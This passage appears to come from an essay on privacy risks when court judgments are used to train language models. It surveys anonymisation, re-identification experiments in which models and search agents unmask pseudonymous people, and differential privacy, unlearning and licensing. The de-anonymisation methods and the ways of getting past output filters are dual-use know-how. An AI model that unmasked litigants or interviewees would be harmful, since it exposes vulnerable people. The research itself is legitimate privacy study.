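The American, Canadian, Chinese and German authorities in the comparison nearly all protect the identity of minors, and none normally publishes dates of birth, bank account numbers or identity numbers. German courts also remove the names of adult parties from judgments, while the others name them in ordinary civil cases, with exceptions. An American judge may let someone sue as "Jane Doe", for example after a sexual assault, or seal a case so that the public cannot read the file. American agencies keep immigration applications confidential and leave veterans' names out of decisions on their benefits.

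Some of these rules cover information that is already public. A litigant's date of birth must stay out of an American federal court filing even if anyone can find it elsewhere. Henderson and colleagues concluded that developers may need to clean text from public websites too. They recommended removing minors' names, dates of birth, and account and identity numbers in virtually every case. They also suggested treating the American court rules as a minimum, because they favour openness the most.

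Decisions about sealing and pseudonyms are harder to turn into a filter because they depend on how a judge sees the circumstances. The researchers therefore tried to train software to predict what a court would do.

### Learning from judges' decisions

The US Board of Immigration Appeals publishes some decisions with the applicant's full name and others with initials. Henderson and colleagues hid the words that referred to the applicant and trained a small model to predict, from one paragraph, which form the board had used. It scored about 80 per cent on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. When the researchers added a sentence to unrelated biographies, the model became more likely to recommend a pseudonym if the sentence mentioned asylum or torture, and less likely if it mentioned a criminal offence. Federal regulations similarly protect information about asylum and torture claims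 but allow disclosure when there is a criminal proceeding.

A second experiment used about 500 paragraphs in which an American court had called someone Jane Doe or Jane Roe. The researchers swapped in 100 ordinary names and measured which version a model gave a higher probability. A model trained on the Pile of Law favoured the pseudonym by about three points more than a standard model did, so it had apparently learned something about when courts use pseudonyms.

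In the third experiment, Henderson and colleagues ran a filter built for American medical privacy rules on decisions by two agencies that assess disabilities, and it flagged something in virtually every decision. It found a doctor's name in about 26 per cent of the workers' compensation decisions but in 0.36 per cent of the veterans' decisions. They think the difference reflects the public's greater interest in holding doctors to account in workers' compensation, where fraud by doctors is more common. A filter that deleted every doctor's name would remove information that the labour department has a reason to publish.

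A score of 80 per cent is good enough for a demonstration but too low for protecting people who fled torture. Even with a higher score, a model that learns from courts' decisions would copy their mistakes, and Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that American judges apply the standards for sealing and pseudonyms inconsistently. Many litigants also never ask for either. A person without a lawyer may not know that a pseudonym is possible, and the filter would then learn to treat cases like hers as needing no protection.

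### What stayed in the dataset

The researchers did not apply these learned filters to the Pile of Law. They checked for Social Security numbers, tried to keep search engines from indexing the collection, and otherwise left most of the text as the courts and agencies had published it. One reason was that some court websites ask anyone who reproduces their rulings to keep them accurate, and automatic filters make errors. The other was that names carry legal meaning. If a filter hides the names in "In Brown, Justice Warren wrote", the reader no longer knows which precedent the judge is citing.

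Research on filters needs unfiltered text, but leaving the text alone makes less sense when the collection is used to train models. People who want their details removed must normally first persuade the court or agency to change its own record, although the researchers promised to consider especially harmful cases individually. The ambulance worker could not have completed that first step while the tribunal refused to anonymise her judgment.

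Henderson and colleagues accept that readers might work out who some pseudonymous litigants are, but answer that these people received the protection the law gives them and knew beforehand how public their cases would be. However, that protection was designed for court records that people read, not for chatbots trained on them.

### Redaction at source

If a court removes identifying details before it publishes a judgment, every later user gets the safer version, and nobody has to check how each of them uses it. German courts do this, but *Robustness of Cross-Domain Anonymisation of Court Decisions* (Adrian, Evert and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of German decisions that the public can read at under 3 per cent, mainly because reliable manual anonymisation costs too much.

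Software could lower the cost. FAU's *Initial results with Amtsgericht (AG) data* describes a language model, built at a university in Bavaria, that finds identifying passages in local court decisions. An early version found 96 per cent of them and an improved one about 98.8 per cent. Even a single missed passage can reveal who someone is. If each decision contained ten such passages and misses were independent of each other, about a third of decisions would keep at least one at the 96 per cent rate, and about one in nine would at 98.8 per cent.

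Human staff also make anonymisation mistakes. After a German court published a badly anonymised judgment, the person concerned sued Openjur, a free database that had copied it. The Hamburg Regional Court held that a republisher is not liable for the court's error, at least if it publishes for journalistic purposes, according to heise online's *Anonymization error*. The developer of a general chatbot would probably not have the same protection.

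Even careful redaction can fail. In *Assessing Anonymity Techniques Employed in German Court Decisions*, Deuber, Keuchen and Christin (2023) gave 54 law students a €30 voucher each to try to recover the anonymised information in 50 published decisions. The students had at most 35 minutes per decision and could use only free online sources. The decisions contained 484 anonymised items, such as names, cities, companies and web addresses. The students reported, with some confidence, that they had recovered 184 of them, and the researchers found sources to support 120 of those.

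The students overcame every method of anonymising, and real initials were especially weak. If a judgment mentions "City B", and only one city in that court's district begins with B, the reader can identify the city. In other decisions the court had blacked out a name everywhere except in one place. Official directories and related court decisions also helped. Most of the 484 items were not names of people, so the study does not show that a quarter of litigants are identifiable. But under the GDPR, text is anonymous only if identifying someone would take more than reasonable effort, and half an hour of a student's time is clearly reasonable.

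### Can a language model undo the redaction?

In the most direct test on judgments, *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) gave language models 7,673 anonymised Swiss rulings from 2019 and asked them to identify the person whose name had been removed. The Federal Supreme Court, which knew the answers, helped check the guesses. Two small models trained on Swiss legal text identified one person. GPT-4, which the researchers tried on only 50 promising rulings, replied that the text did not name the person.

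The researchers then chose seven rulings they had already traced to real people by hand, and built a database of press articles with about a hundred related to each ruling. A search tool picked the five most relevant passages and passed them to the model. GPT-4 now got at least part of the right name in five of the seven cases, but the full name in only one. It missed the two cases the researchers had found easiest. They concluded that the risk was minimal for the vast majority of rulings, but advised courts to repeat such tests regularly.

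*Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) used a similar method on Wikipedia biographies, clinical notes and rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. One model searched a collection of background documents and another filled in the masked passages, recovering up to 80 per cent of them. Accuracy rose with the amount of background text.

The Swiss result looks dated now that models can search the web themselves. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports matching up to 68 per cent of pseudonymous internet users, with nine in ten matches correct. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had posted about themselves on Reddit, removed the names, and asked fifteen model set-ups to identify the people. The best five named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of the interviews, taking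 from 41 seconds to about four minutes per interview. Three models with openly available weights identified 15 to 28 per cent without web search, using what they had learned in training.

Wen and Li also tested ways of hiding the person's identity. They measured the average success of twelve set-ups on 143 interviews that at least one model had solved.

| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Correct identifications |
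|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Names and similar details masked | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Passages that attackers relied on removed | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After ordinary masking, at least one model could still identify 85.3 per cent of these people, because a job, a project and a date together can single someone out. Replacing details with false ones worked better, but a court cannot put false facts into a judgment that lawyers will cite.

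These figures overstate the danger to most litigants. The people in the interviews had put details of their lives on their own websites, and the 143 interviews were ones the models could solve. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 real anonymised interviews, they could confirm a match for only 43, or 3.4 per cent. A warehouse worker with an unfair dismissal claim probably leaves fewer traces online than a film critic. The risk is higher for a litigant whose case reached the newspapers, as the seven Swiss rulings had. It is highest where the court has also published a version with names, because a model may find that version by searching for a distinctive phrase.

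### Masking names and removing copies before training

A developer that cannot change the court's version can still replace names with codes in its own copy before training, so the model is never trained on the link between the claimant and her diagnosis in that document. OpenAI's masking tool works at this stage. A developer can keep the names of leading cases by exempting anything in the form of a citation from masking.

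*Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) adjusts the training step instead of the text. It takes a BERT model, which learns by guessing hidden words, and specialises it on new documents while keeping it from memorizing direct identifiers, such as names, and indirect ones. The method was tested on medical records and on 15,496 sentences from judgments, and on both it balanced accuracy and privacy better than the alternatives tested. The results concern a small model that fills gaps, so they are only suggestive for chatbots.

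The evidence on how safe masking can be is mixed. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier (2026) combined many detection programs on clinical notes and considers the result "very safe". But a clinical note usually says less than an employment judgment about someone's job, family and quarrels, and masking at the scale of a web crawl is likely to be less safe still. In *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), two officials of the German federal data protection authority, advise assuming, when in doubt, that personal data remain in the training text.

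Removing duplicates takes less work. Software gives each page a short fingerprint based on its sequences of words, compares the fingerprints, and keeps one copy of pages that nearly match. This helps because models are more likely to memorize repeated text. Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained on text without duplicates reproduced memorized passages about a tenth as often and performed no worse. For most people in the employment register, removing duplicates may be nearly enough to prevent word-for-word recall. But it misses retellings, and it doesn't help when a developer trains the model on the same judgment many times during fine-tuning.

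### Differentially private training

Masking and duplicate removal reduce the risk by an amount that nobody can state in advance. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one piece of training text can change the finished model. A training method M satisfies it if, for any dataset D, any dataset D′ that is the same except that one piece is blank, and any set of outcomes S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

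Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values are stricter. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails. With ε = 2, and ignoring δ, adding a passage to the training data can multiply the probability that the model reveals some detail by at most e², or about 7.4, so a probability of one in a million could rise to about 7.4 in a million. The limit holds for every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet.

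In the usual method, the software calculates how each training passage would adjust the model's weights, shrinks any large adjustment to a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total before updating the weights. The model still learns patterns that thousands of judgments share, but the noise mostly hides a detail that appears in only one.

The main example at scale is Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-weight model trained privately from the start on 13 trillion tokens. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. The team ran the usual extraction test on about a million training passages and found no exact or approximate memorization, while every ordinary Gemma model showed some. VaultGemma was the largest openly released model of its kind when it came out, and it was still Google's showcase in June 2026, when Sinha (2026) described the software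 behind it in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*.

Training with this noise makes a model much less capable. VaultGemma answered 11 per cent of a set of trivia questions correctly, against 40 per cent for an ordinary Google model of the same size. Google Research's *VaultGemma* compares the model's abilities with those of non-private models from about five years earlier, and adds that the noise makes training less stable and requires much larger batches of text and more computation. A legal model trained this way might know how tribunals usually treat late claims but not know a precedent that only a few judgments mention, a gap that lawyers would notice.

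The guarantee also protects a passage of 1,024 tokens, not a person. A long judgment may fill ten passages. For all ten, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is too large to give any practical protection, although the real leakage is probably far below this worst case. Copies on other websites add more passages. To protect claimants, a developer would have to treat everything about one person as a single unit, which is hard when the text is not sorted by person.

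It takes less computation to train the general model normally and use differential privacy only when fine-tuning it on judgments. The VaultGemma team warns that this can create false confidence, because the original training text remains unprotected. The approach is still attractive for court records because the risk of memorization is greater during fine-tuning. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares private and ordinary fine-tuning on four small models, including VaultGemma to test whether private pretraining affects how a model handles sensitive text introduced later.

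### Output filters and unlearning

Filters work on the finished model's answers. One kind blocks any long run of words that matches the training text. Daphne Ippolito and colleagues showed in a 2023 paper that even a perfect filter of this kind is easy to get around by asking for the text in a slightly different style. Such a filter would also let through short statements about a claimant.

Developers can also instruct the model not to identify people. In Wen and Li's tests, this cut correct identifications from 75.1 to 21.6 per cent, more than any change to the text did. But one model never named anyone, while another named a specific person in 139 of 143 interviews. Among the answers that withheld a name, 58 per cent still described the person in detail, and in 37 per cent the model had already found the name during its search. Someone who downloads the weights can also leave out both the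 filters and the instructions.

Once a claimant complains, the only certain way to remove her judgment's influence is to retrain the model without it. A developer can reduce the retraining needed by splitting the data among several smaller models and retraining only the one trained on her judgment, usually with some loss of quality. Most methods of "unlearning" adjust the existing weights to make the unwanted text less likely. These methods are fast but may hide information without removing it. Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal reported in 2023 that attackers with access to the weights recovered supposedly deleted facts 38 per cent of the time.

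Unlearning can damage other parts of the model too. *Position* (2025), which lists ways that unlearning could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, acknowledges that it can reduce a model's accuracy. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* found that removing some people's details from the training text can cause a model to memorize other people's. Removing details only when a claimant complains could therefore protect that person while exposing someone who hasn't complained. Masking every claimant before training avoids this.

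### Licences and a purpose for the model

None of these safeguards controls what people do with a model that works as intended. Suppose a university trains a model on anonymised employment judgments to study which claims succeed, and a recruitment company later adapts it to guess which applicants are likely to sue. Even if the weights reveal nothing about any claimant, this use would still harm the applicants, who are not in the training data.

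A licence can limit reuse by naming the permitted uses, as the Find Case Law licences do. Henderson and colleagues released the Pile of Law for non-commercial use only, but some of its sources came under their own licences, which may not allow anyone to add restrictions. Licences can also cover the model. The licence for BLOOM, a large open model released in 2022, prohibits uses such as spreading personal information to harm someone or predicting whether a person will commit a crime, and anyone who passes the model on must include these limits. Such a licence is weaker than a purpose limit because it allows every use it does not forbid.

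The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier go further in *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024), arguing that the law should regulate the trained model as well as the data. In a later paper they propose that whoever trains a model must state its purpose, and that nobody may use the model for anything else. They are concerned about the power that comes from owning a model, which can affect people far beyond those in the training data. If the university's model is anonymous, the GDPR would let the recruitment company use it without a compatibility test. The proposal would forbid that use because it falls outside the university's stated purpose.

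The EU's AI Act already contains a related idea. It regulates systems according to their intended purpose, and a company that puts a system to a new, high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, takes on the provider's duties. The Act allows this change if the company meets those duties, whereas Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would forbid it.

Enforcement is difficult because a regulator cannot tell from a model's answers what its developer promised, and licensing bodies such as The National Archives seem to do little checking. But the most harmful uses tend to be products with customers and advertisements. A regulator can ask the company selling an applicant-screening tool which model it uses and what that model was for, which is easier than discovering what went into a training run. A small firm that uses such a model privately would probably escape notice.

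Openly released models are a harder case, because a licence binds only those who accept it, and copies spread. Two of the five best set-ups in Wen and Li's tests used open-weight models, so the companies with closed models no longer control this ability. A statute could bind every user, as the American act on driver records does, and would reach recruitment companies and insurers, but it would hardly deter a stalker with a copy on his own computer. For models that anyone can download, protection has to be in place before training, mainly through masking.

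A different objection is that the proposal fits general chatbots poorly. A purpose broad enough to cover them excludes almost nothing, and a narrower one would prohibit them. The proposal therefore works best for specialised models, such as one fine-tuned on tribunal decisions.

Lawyers and researchers worry that such limits would deprive them of useful tools. Henderson and colleagues hoped that their collection would improve access to justice, but a non-commercial licence excludes start-ups that want to help tenants as well as those that profile them. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, argues that a complete public collection of legal data is becoming a regulatory precondition for AI in the justice system, because the AI Act requires representative data. But a purpose limit can explicitly allow commercial legal research. It could also make more text available. German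 courts withhold most of their decisions, partly because they must make each one safe for any reader. They could give less heavily redacted versions to researchers and legal publishers who accept a fixed purpose, without reducing what the public can read now.
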